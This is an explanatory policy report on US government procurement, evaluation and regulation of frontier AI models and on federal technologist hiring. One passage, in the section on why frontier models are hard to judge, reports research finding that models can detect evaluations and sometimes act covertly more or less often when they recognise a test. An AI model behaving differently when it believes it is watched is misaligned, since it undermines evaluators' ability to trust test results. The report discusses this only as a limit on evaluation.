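# Whether governments can be smart buyers and regulators of frontier AI

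## What a smart buyer is and why frontier AI tests the idea

Governments are large customers for artificial intelligence, and some also test and regulate the companies that make it. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raise the hardest questions. They can draft a letter, write software or summarise a court file from a typed instruction. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, build them, and the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A state that depends on these companies as suppliers while supervising them needs staff who understand the product and have enough access and authority to act on what they know.

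A smart buyer is a purchaser with enough in-house knowledge to decide what to buy, from whom, and whether it got what it paid for. In *Sharing Power*, the public administration scholar Donald F. Kettl (1993) applied the term to a government that knows what it wants and can judge what it has bought. From case studies that included a federal telephone system and nuclear weapons production, he concluded that government had largely been a poor judge of private markets, and that its problems grew as those markets became less competitive. In *Contracting Fairness*, his testimony to Congress, Kettl (2016) described smart buying as three steps: specify clearly what to buy, choose good suppliers, and watch the quality of what arrives.

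The seller of a complicated product knows what it costs to make and where it fails. A buyer without that knowledge loses money in two ways, because it cannot tell a fair price from a high one and cannot reward quality. If a careful product and a careless one look alike, the careless one wins on price, and sellers have reason to spend on appearance. In an example Kettl gave Congress, the federal personnel office paid a contractor for background checks partly by the number of security clearances it approved, which was easier to measure than the quality of the investigations. Investigators later found that the company had certified checks as complete when they were not.

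Executives at AI companies describe the Pentagon in similar terms. Many of those interviewed for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) believed that some contracts went to the firms with the best marketing because the department lacked the knowledge to pick the best technology. Sellers may be biased about their customers, but federal officials also report a shortage of expertise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials at five agencies for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials at all five said that limited access to experts such as data scientists made AI hard to buy. One team at the Department of Veterans Affairs had struggled to write the criteria for choosing between bidders.

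### The four abilities

Kettl's steps don't cover what a buyer can do once the goods turn out to be bad. To handle a whole purchase, a buyer such as a school hiring a caterer needs four abilities: to specify, evaluate, enforce and exit.

A buyer specifies a purchase by describing it in terms that someone can later check. A school, for example, would ask for "a hot meal for 300 pupils at noon, with vegetables and no nuts" rather than "healthy lunches". The US military's Maven programme, which uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, began without well-defined requirements because the Defense Department wanted the technology quickly. Officials told GAO that they then could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. Good procedure may not be enough to prevent this. *What to Buy* (2013) compared more than 200 federal contracts for information technology services and found no significant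 link between five contract features, several of them officially recommended, and the ratings of the investments the contracts served. Ratings are a rough measure, so this result is weak evidence on its own, but senior officials interviewed for the study also said that defining requirements was difficult.

Evaluating means finding out whether the lunches match the order. The head teacher can taste the food, but the school needs a laboratory, or someone who knows how to use one, to detect traces of nuts.

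Enforcing the contract means making the caterer put things right. The contract has to let the school withhold payment after a failed nut test, and the school has to be willing to do it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Its officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. Even when a contract includes audit rights, technical complexity and restricted access often make meaningful oversight infeasible, according to *Fairness Theatre* (2026).

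A buyer exits by changing supplier or refusing the deal. The school can do so if another caterer works nearby or if it still has a kitchen. If it has sold the ovens and only the caterer knows which pupils have allergies, it faces lock-in. This means the buyer loses its bargaining power because leaving would take too much money, lose too much data or disrupt too many habits. US Army officials told GAO that they rejected proposals for targeting software priced at around $300,000 per infantry vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licence fees for the fleet. They did so at the proposal stage, when refusing is easiest.

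### What an evaluation consists of

The AI counterpart of the nut test is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a benefits office wants a model to summarise claims. The office collects a few hundred old claims that the developer has never seen. It has the model summarise each one several times, because the same request can produce different answers, and marks the results against summaries by experienced staff. It then compares the score with a rival model's or with a pass mark set beforehand.

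Safety testing follows the same pattern with other tasks. A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. A propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. Testers also attack the safeguards, trying to extract answers the model should refuse to give. Much of the skill lies in elicitation, which means finding the instructions and tools that bring out a model's best performance. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester didn't bring out its full ability, so failing to find a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

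What a tester can learn also depends on access.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it helps to establish | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | The service that customers use | How the product on sale behaves | A refusal can hide an ability |
| Interface with safeguards removed | A version without training to refuse, or with the filters off | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Results still depend on the tester's prompts |
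| Internal documents | The developer's test results, training details and safeguard designs | Whether the company's claims hold up, and where to look for faults | The developer wrote them and selects them |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up the trained model, or equivalent access to its workings | Hidden behaviour that questions alone can miss | Highest risk of leaks and theft |

These levels do not quite form a single scale. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate matters, so an evaluator may have extensive documentation but only the public interface. They call the first two rows of the table black-box access, because the tester sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access opens up the model's internal workings, and grey-box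 access lies in between. A developer can grant much of this deeper access without handing over the weights, by letting evaluators work on its premises or through a special interface to its own servers.

Time is often the tightest limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and the private evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, in practice, developers still decide what outsiders may see.

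### Why frontier models are harder to judge

Governments have bought weapons and nuclear plants that few officials understood, so buying from a seller who knows more is not new. Frontier models add several difficulties, starting with how to specify what the product must do. A buyer can set an acceptable error rate for a face-matching system, which has one job, but a general-purpose model will attempt anything a user can describe, often with no agreed standard for a correct answer. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that evaluation is difficult even where checking should be easiest, citing an experiment in which AI-written programs passed their automatic tests but were still frequently unfit for use. They conclude that British police forces should pause operational use of such models. A less cautious buyer could test the model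 only on its own task, as the benefits office does, and that works for one task. But Relins and Birks argue that findings carry over poorly to other tasks, so each new use needs fresh evidence, while starting one takes only a prompt.

The product can also change after the test. Developers adjust a model, its filters or its hidden instructions without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers on what they disclose about such changes. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a version that a customer could hold fixed, and none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in the safety documents. Six had terms of use that restrict outside testing or may discourage it. The scoring relied on public material, and a government could secure more by contract.

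The frequency of silent changes is less certain. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 online model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so the result is better evidence about hosting companies than about the closed models that governments mostly buy from frontier developers.

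Benchmarks, the standard tests that let buyers compare models, also become less useful over time because they help only while the scores differ. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), which studied 60 benchmarks, calls one saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the leading models. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, was once the usual benchmark. Several frontier models now score above 90 on it, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among those whose developers report no MMLU score. An official who copied an MMLU threshold from an old tender would be asking for a number that some leading suppliers no longer publish.

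Models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with two co-authors from AISI, had 12 models classify 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each closed developer's newest model did better than its predecessors. But the models were asked directly whether each transcript was a test, and a model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. The research reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) is mixed, with some experiments finding that awareness of a test changed how often models acted covertly and another finding at most small effects on answers. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use, but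 nobody can yet say how much weaker.

Few suppliers compete at the frontier, which makes it harder for a government to leave one and switch to another. A buyer's power depends on how many other sellers it could turn to and how much of the seller's income it provides, and a company with a huge private market can do without a government department's business. British local authority officials interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026) already describe having almost no alternative AI suppliers. Open-weight models offer a fallback. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, suggested that this fallback may now be a capable system. However, a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still found a material gap on cybersecurity tasks.

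Finally, most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in one quarter, or $107,000 per employee per month, according to Kabir's *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026). OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and paid them an average of £2.3 million each, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026). About two-thirds of that was in shares, which no government can offer, but the rest still averaged close to £800,000 per person.

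### The state as buyer and as regulator

A state can use what its experts learn both as a buyer and as a regulator. Its contract power as a buyer lets it set conditions, withhold payment and leave, but only with a company that wants its business and only on terms the company has accepted. Its legal power as a regulator applies to every company within the scope of a law, including those that don't sell to the state. For example, a school can stop using a caterer, but a food inspector can stop the caterer's kitchen from serving any customers.

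Regulators and buyers have different ways to get information that a company would rather not give. Many American local governments ask AI vendors to complete a voluntary sheet of 23 questions about their products. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people on both sides. They found that vendors often treated the exercise as marketing and left out detail that buyers needed. A regulator with the right statute can demand the missing information, while a buyer can refuse to sign without it if it has another supplier to turn to and staff who would notice the omission.

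Buying and regulating frontier AI require the same scarce experts. Someone who can design a test of whether a model helps with hacking can help a government choose a supplier or check a company's compliance with a law. According to GAO, CAISI intends to evaluate AI systems with agencies and companies and to develop methods for others to use, so its planned work covers both uses.

Sharing experts between buying and regulating saves money, but it can create conflicts between the two roles. A government that runs its offices on a model has a reason not to find that model unsafe. Companies may give official testers less access if they expect the findings to reach the people negotiating prices. Officials can also threaten regulation to win a commercial concession, or use a purchase to impose rules that no legislature has passed. These risks are inferred from incentives, so they need checking against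 cases. Some support for the last one comes from an argument in older research cited by Kuehnert and colleagues that purchased AI systems in effect make policy, because the vendor's design choices end up governing how officials treat the public.

### Who does what in American purchasing

In the United States, several bodies act as the buyer. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues memoranda on how federal agencies should buy and use AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), the central purchasing agency, negotiates prices and terms that the whole government can use, and runs a catalogue of approved vendors called the Federal Supply Schedule. The agencies decide what they need, place orders through GSA or sign their own contracts, and are supposed to monitor what they receive. Some can also buy outside the ordinary purchasing rules. The Defense Department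 did so in July 2025 through agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Agencies often buy a developer's software through a reseller, a firm that holds a government contract and sells other companies' software through it. This spares the developer much of the paperwork, but it can leave the agency with contractual rights against a firm that did not build the model and cannot change it. GSA is trying to deal directly with the technology companies through OneGov, its programme of government-wide agreements.

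## The White House budget office's memoranda on buying AI

OMB turns a president's policy on AI into tasks for federal agencies. An executive order can call for trustworthy AI, but a contracting officer, who signs for the government, has to know what to ask bidders and which terms to put in the contract. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls the memoranda "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that convert high-level principles into structures and procedures.

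OMB issued three memoranda on buying AI between September 2024 and December 2025: M-24-18, M-25-22 and M-26-04. A fourth memorandum, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI. It also affects contracts, because an agency often can't follow it unless the supplier provides enough information. None of the four applies to national security systems, so they don't cover some of the government's most sensitive AI.

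### The 2024 memorandum

The Biden administration's OMB issued *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18) in September 2024. The memo's strictest rules covered AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Contracts for such systems had to give the agency enough access and time to test them, or require the vendor to supply detailed results from its own real-world tests. An agency that ran an independent evaluation had to use data it had chosen itself.

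OMB also wrote separate rules for generative AI bought for general use across an agency, which is how many offices acquire a frontier chatbot. Vendors would have to document how they trained and evaluated the model and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They would also have to label realistic AI-made images, audio and video, and take steps against harmful output. An agency could count test documents from the US AI Safety Institute towards these requirements.

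The memorandum's rules for ordinary AI contracts applied from 23 March 2025, and OMB replaced the whole memorandum 11 days later. GAO dates its end earlier, to an executive order of January 2025. Either way, agencies had almost no time to use it, so nobody can say how well its clauses would have worked.

### Buying AI step by step

OMB issued the replacement, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), on 3 April 2025. It is 13 pages long, compared with more than 30 for its predecessor, and covers a purchase from the first idea to the end of the contract. It applies to contracts agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts they extend after that date.

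An agency starts by identifying what it needs. It brings together a team from fields such as purchasing, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, law and budgeting to list the risks and decide whether the planned use is likely to be high-impact. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, even if a human makes the final decision.

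For high-impact uses, an agency must follow seven minimum practices: test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, arrange human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to document their compliance and told them to stop using any high-impact system that fell short. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The purchasing memorandum requires contracts to make compliance with these practices possible. An agency can't write an impact assessment, for example, if the vendor won't describe the data used to develop the model.

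The team then researches the market. OMB asks agencies to look beyond their usual suppliers and to watch products work in conditions close to real use. It strongly encourages performance-based terms, which describe the result the agency wants and leave the method to the vendor. These terms come with a surveillance plan, which sets out how the agency will check the results. OMB warns that government staff should expect to play a more active role in this kind of monitoring.

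When bids arrive, agencies must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must let them keep testing afterwards, for example every quarter. For its own independent evaluations, the agency must use data that it has chosen, that resembles real use and that the vendor hasn't seen. OMB allows an alternative in which the vendor runs the tests and reports them in enough detail for someone else to check, if practicable. An agency short of testers is likely to choose that alternative and then rely on the vendor's account of the product.

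The contract terms on vendor lock-in cover knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code produced under the contract, and clear licensing and pricing. Separate terms set out who owns what and bar the vendor from training its commercial models on non-public agency data without consent. Before launch, an appropriate agency official must authorise the system to operate. The agency then monitors it, periodically checks whether it is worth the money and, where practicable, sets criteria for retiring it. If the agency decides not to renew the contract, it works with the vendor to get its data back in a usable format.

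OMB also tells agencies to maximise their use of AI developed and produced in the United States. This hardly limits an agency choosing between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It matters more when an agency wants to leave a vendor, because it discourages falling back on Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

### What OMB kept, dropped and added

| Subject | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
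| Data for independent tests | Chosen by the agency, where AI affects rights or safety | Same rule for AI contracts generally, "where applicable" |
| Publishing test results | Contracts must not stop agencies disclosing them | Contracts must not stop agencies disclosing them internally |
| Lock-in | Portability, knowledge transfer, open pricing, no fees for taking data out | Similar terms, but no mention of fees for taking data out |
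| Training on agency data | Needs the agency's consent | Same rule, limited to non-public data |
| Serious AI incidents | Vendor reports within 72 hours, or in a timely manner, where practicable | No counterpart |
| Discrimination testing | Vendor supplies results by demographic group, where appropriate | No specific contract term |
| General-purpose generative AI | Training and test documents, red-teaming results, labels, safeguards | No separate rules, but a promise of guides |
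| Training for buyers | Appendix on what staff should learn | No counterpart |
| Shared knowledge | GSA should explore an online collection | GSA must build one within 200 days |
| American-made AI | No counterpart | Agencies maximise its use |
| End of use | Vendor hands over documents when the contract ends | Adds criteria for retirement and a close-out stage |

Many clauses in the 2024 memorandum had qualifications such as "where practicable", so replacing it with a shorter one weakened the binding requirements less than the difference in length suggests. The new memorandum is stricter in places. For example, its testing terms apply to ordinary office chatbots, while the 2024 version applied them only to systems affecting rights or safety.

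The missing incident-reporting clause is a more serious loss. If a frontier model starts leaking data or giving dangerous answers, its developer will often know before any customer does. An agency can still write a reporting deadline into its own contract, but it has to think of doing so and persuade the vendor to agree.

### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, issued that December, explains how agencies should carry out the order. The memorandum covers agencies' purchases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sets out two "unbiased AI principles".

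Under the first principle, truth-seeking, a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, it should be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

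A contracting officer could have testers check whether a model meets part of the first principle. The testers would write some questions with known answers and others that the evidence can't settle, then count how often the model answers the first kind correctly and expresses uncertainty about the second. The result would apply only to the subjects tested. Someone would also have to decide which questions are settled, which is easy for a filing deadline and hard for a disputed historical event.

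Neutrality is harder to verify because the rule depends partly on what the developer intended. A tester may find a slant in a model's answers but can't tell from them whether the developer put it there or it came from the training text. One method OMB mentions uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best case for a tax cut, then the best case for a tax rise, and compare the length, tone and refusals. But the tester must first judge that the two requests are equivalent, and equal treatment can conflict with truth-seeking where the evidence favours one side.

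Most of the evidence comes from the vendor. At a minimum, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, user guides, a feedback channel, and a model, system or data card. The card is the developer's own summary, often covering training, known risks and test scores. Frontier developers already publish most of this for all their customers. OMB doesn't require the card to report a test of either principle.

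An agency that wants more information can ask for the model's standing instructions, its content filters, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy the rules of a US state or a foreign government. But it should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable.

An officer can therefore confirm that the documents arrived without learning whether the model complies. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's guide for contractors, notes that the memorandum requires information about models but does not bar any particular one. In the online publication Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A reasonable defence of relying on disclosure is that an official federal test of neutrality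 would let whichever party held office define a neutral answer.

The memorandum lets agencies enforce the principles by telling them to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Someone has to establish the violation first, however. Agencies must let staff report suspect answers, but the same question can produce different answers, so one bad answer proves little until someone has repeated the question many times. If the agency bought through a reseller, a correction also depends on the developer's willingness to help. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

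The Pentagon issued its own instructions on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline for updating agency policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that they consist of a covering memo and three templates. The office that needs the AI uses the first template to select what the vendor must disclose. The second lists the documents bidders must submit, and the third supplies contract wording. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the language to the purchase and its risks. The templates save officers from drafting this language themselves, but none is a test of a model's answers.

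### A chatbot for benefits questions

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants a public chatbot to explain who qualifies and how to apply. It first has to decide whether the chatbot is high-impact. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions on benefits, including people's ability to apply for them. A chatbot that only explains a form may not meet that test, but one that wrongly tells claimants they don't qualify may stop them from applying, even though no official has made a decision. If the agency concludes that a system in a listed category isn't high-impact, it must record the decision and publish a summary with its reasons.

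A cautious agency would treat this chatbot as high-impact. Its staff would then face the following judgements.

| Judgement | Source | Skill needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the chatbot high-impact? | M-25-21, M-25-22 | Benefits law, and knowing how claimants act on advice |
| How good must the answers be? | M-25-22 | Casework experience and statistics |
| Which bidder's system meets that standard? | M-25-22 | Building a hidden test and scoring models |
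| Is the evidence on the two principles enough? | M-26-04 | Reading model cards and designing paired prompts |
| What may the vendor do with claimants' questions? | M-25-22 | Privacy and intellectual property law |
| What must the agency be able to take to another supplier? | M-25-22 | Software design and contract drafting |
| Is the system secure enough to launch? | M-25-22 | Cybersecurity |
| Do the benefits justify the risks? | M-25-21 | An independent reviewer, and an official able to weigh the findings and sign |
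| When does a person take over, and how can a claimant appeal? | M-25-21 | Service design and appeals procedure |
| Has the chatbot got worse, and is it still worth its price? | M-25-21, M-25-22 | Repeated testing and cost analysis |

These skills matter when choosing between bidders. Suppose the team tests two systems on 500 past questions, and one answers 475 correctly (95%) and the other 480 (96%). Each score has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the gap may be chance, and an official who doesn't know this could pay more for a system that is no better. The mistakes also range from a wrong opening time, which wastes a journey, to a wrong deadline, which can cost someone a month's income. Caseworkers would have to sort the errors by seriousness before the totals meant much.

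The agency could start with a pilot instead, because OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, the agency should still follow the practices and let people opt out. A pilot is a sensible way to find out what claimants ask. But OMB sets no maximum length, so a little-tested chatbot could stay a pilot for a long time.

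### What auditors and agency documents show

GAO's April 2026 review gives the most detailed account of how agencies buy AI. Its auditors studied 13 acquisitions at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements, though the sample isn't statistically representative. Agencies awarded all 44 by February 2025, before M-25-22 existed, so the review mostly shows the problems the memorandum had to solve.

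Officials at the five agencies GAO interviewed described problems in six areas: finding experts, protecting data and intellectual property, slow purchasing procedures, defining requirements, testing, and pricing. GAO found that M-25-22 addresses all six, but agencies appear to need considerable skill to follow its short instructions. Emergency managers who used AI to assess disaster damage couldn't share its output with state and federal partners because they hadn't secured the data rights at the start. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency brought lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff together for two days to discuss data rights for Maven, and officials still wanted more training afterwards.

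GAO could check more directly whether agencies met their duty to share knowledge with each other. As of September 2025, none of the four departments' policies required staff to record lessons from AI purchases. The Department of Veterans Affairs had retired a tool that searched survey answers for signs of suicide risk because it decided the tool added too little to justify its cost. Staff recorded no lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. Disaster officials told a vendor that their damage model did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, but they kept no record for colleagues using the same contract.

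Officials from all the agencies told GAO that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own and would welcome vetted contract terms. The four departments accepted GAO's recommendation to collect lessons systematically. GSA has since written a standard AI clause, due to take effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

OMB also required each agency to post, within 180 days, a plan for complying with M-25-21, based on an OMB template, and to post another every two years until 2036. These plans describe what agencies intend to do, so they are weak evidence that anyone has tested a chatbot. The public summaries of waivers and high-impact decisions should be more revealing, because they give reasons for particular choices, which outsiders can question.

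Departments have turned the purchasing rules into their own procedures at different speeds. In February 2026, the Department of the Interior's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) set out how to buy AI by contract. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), which carries out M-26-04, set mandatory policy, internal controls and documentation standards on 8 May, after OMB's 11 March deadline for that work.

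### Light rules and scarce staff

The administration argues that lighter rules would let agencies adopt AI faster. In a White House (2025) announcement of the April memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed the government's slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Some of GAO's evidence supports him. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer innovative. Two years is also long enough to make a frontier model's original test results nearly useless.

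Long lists of requirements can also keep new companies out. A ten-person firm may decide not to bid because it can't spread the cost of compliance lawyers over many contracts, as Google can. Under M-24-18, agencies could even ask vendors how much energy was used to train a model, which has little to do with the task and which a small company building on someone else's model might not know. If such rules drive away bidders, they weaken the competition that lets an agency switch vendors.

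The number of purchases is another reason to keep rules short. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 1,110 reported AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. No agency could review every tool that sorts email or drafts a letter as closely as a high-impact use, so concentrating effort on high-impact uses seems right.

But shorter rules leave more to judgement, so they need more capable staff. An office with no one who can run tests can comply with an instruction to test "to the greatest extent practicable" by doing almost nothing. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, makes a similar argument about waivers. It says the acquisition workforce is shrinking through retirements, buyouts and layoffs just as the strategy requires it to exercise more discretion, and calls the resulting gap a risk to the integrity of procurement. GAO's *Artificial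 Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of responsible AI at the Pentagon, found workforce problems in the office that oversees responsible AI and recommended action on them. Both papers concern the Pentagon, which is unusually large, but the civilian officials GAO interviewed for its review of AI purchases described the same shortage of experts.

Written rules can make this shortage hard to see. An office without specialists can still collect a model card, file an impact assessment and insert the right clauses, and its records will look much like those of an office that tested the system. Cutting paperwork helps if staff use the time saved to test systems. OMB's 2025 purchasing memorandum extended the testing duty to more contracts but left out the earlier appendix on training the people who buy AI. M-25-21 does urge agencies to recruit and train technical staff, but it sets no hiring targets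 and provides no money.

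## Recruiting technologists into the US government, 2023 to 2026

The US government has run two large drives to recruit technologists, one under President Biden from October 2023 and one under President Trump from December 2025. In the year between them, federal agencies lost more than 19,000 technology workers.

### The AI Talent Surge

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 launched the National AI Talent Surge. In its first five months, agencies hired more than 150 people directly, and two central programmes that lend technologists to agencies hired another 22, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The total had passed 200 by late July 2024 (Government Executive, 2024) and stood at 250 in October by the White House's count, according to Hickok. Agencies outside the Defense Department planned to hire more than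 500 additional people by September 2025. The Defense Department had a separate plan to hire over 9,000.

Only some of these people could test a model, because the White House's count of "AI and AI-enabling roles" included lawyers, programme managers and recruiters as well as data scientists and software engineers. Two fellowship programmes, for example, expected to take on 114 technologists in 2024, of whom the task force classed 35 as AI-specific.

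The recruits were spread thinly across agencies. By the end of March 2024, just over 15 agencies had brought in at least one new person for an AI or AI-enabling role. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, planned an AI Corps of 50 technologists to work on areas such as border security and cyber defence.

Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, a policy analysis by LawAI. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, therefore opened two faster routes for AI jobs. Direct hire lets managers skip the rating and ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. Schedule A, an older category of appointment outside the competitive system, lets agencies adjust qualifications and hire temporary staff for up to four years. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from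 the think tank Brookings, found that about a third of AI job listings used a fast route, compared with 17% of other technical listings.

### The losses of 2025

President Trump began shrinking the federal workforce in January 2025, largely through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk. On his first day in office, he renamed the US Digital Service, a White House unit of engineers and designers who repaired public services, the US DOGE Service. Twenty-one employees who had joined the unit before DOGE existed later resigned together in protest, according to CBS News' *21 DOGE staffers, whose employment predated Musk agency, resign*. The unit shrank from more than 160 employees when Trump took office to 79 by mid-March, according to WRTV's *Inside DOGE’s ‘hostile takeover’ of the US Digital Service*.

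GSA closed 18F, its in-house technology consultancy, on 1 March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reported about 85 dismissals. Thomas Shedd, the GSA official who announced the closure, linked it to an instruction to cut "non-essential consulting", according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). But agencies with no engineers of their own could ask 18F for advice on technology projects. After the closure, they were more likely to have to pay a contractor for the same advice.

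The cuts probably hit the new AI recruits especially hard. Agencies can dismiss staff more easily during probation, which can last up to three years, and many people hired in the surge were still on probation. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who helped hire about 250 AI experts, estimated in April 2025 that about 10% of them were still in government (Bennett 2025, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). This is one person's estimate, made after she had resigned, but other former officials also told Bennett that most of the group had gone. A year later, Brookings still found it unclear how many AI specialists the government had lost.

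The figures for technology workers in general are more reliable because they come from OPM records. Between 20 January and 31 December 2025, 19,519 people left federal jobs in IT management, computing, data science and telecommunications, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). After new hires, the net loss was 17,228. Formal layoffs accounted for only about 450 of the departures. Another 8,910 IT and telecommunications staff took a government-wide offer of deferred resignation, MeriTalk reported. The administration stresses that most people weren't laid off, while many former employees say they left because managers had threatened them with layoffs or because the workplace had become toxic.

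### AI tools in place of lost staff

The administration promoted AI while it cut jobs. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) reports that DOGE explicitly tied AI adoption to efficiency and a smaller workforce. If AI tools can do the work of the people who left, the losses matter less than one would expect from the totals.

Some evidence fits this view. Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before, while the federal workforce fell by about 10%, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told Nextgov/FCW in January 2026 that the departures had caused "quite a bit of disruption" but no major system disruptions.

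There were smaller failures, however. According to Nextgov/FCW, the loss of technologists stalled the overhaul of a system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis and slowed the modernisation of the tax service's computers. The count of AI uses is also a poor measure of how much work the tools do. Clearer reporting rules explain part of the increase, and nearly 60% of the uses whose status Brookings could establish were still pilots or had not started. Contractors had helped build 72% of the uses in full operation, so agencies still needed people who could supervise suppliers.

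A frontier model can write test code and grade thousands of answers, which might let one skilled evaluator do the work of several. It helps much less in an office with no evaluator, because someone has to decide what counts as a good answer and check the grading. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses in operation lacked some of the information OMB requires about how agencies control the risks of those uses. An agency can't fix this just by buying more AI, though staff shortages may not be the cause.

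### The US Tech Force

OPM announced the US Tech Force on 15 December 2025. It planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for terms of one or two years. Advertised salaries ran from $150,000 to $200,000, according to Fortune (2025). OPM finds and assesses the candidates, but each agency hires them, pays them and chooses their projects.

OPM named 29 companies as the first Tech Force partners, among them OpenAI, Google's public sector business, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and xAI. Anthropic was not on the list. The companies can offer training and mentors, and have agreed to consider the program's members for jobs afterwards. They can also nominate experienced managers to join the government on unpaid leave. OPM was recruiting more than 100 managers from partner companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*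 (2026).

| Date | Progress of the Tech Force |
| --- | --- |
| February 2026 | 6,000 applications |
| May 2026 | About 200 people hired, 10 of them at work |
| June 2026 | About 60 at work |
| November 2026 | About 500 at work, against a goal of 1,000 for the first group |

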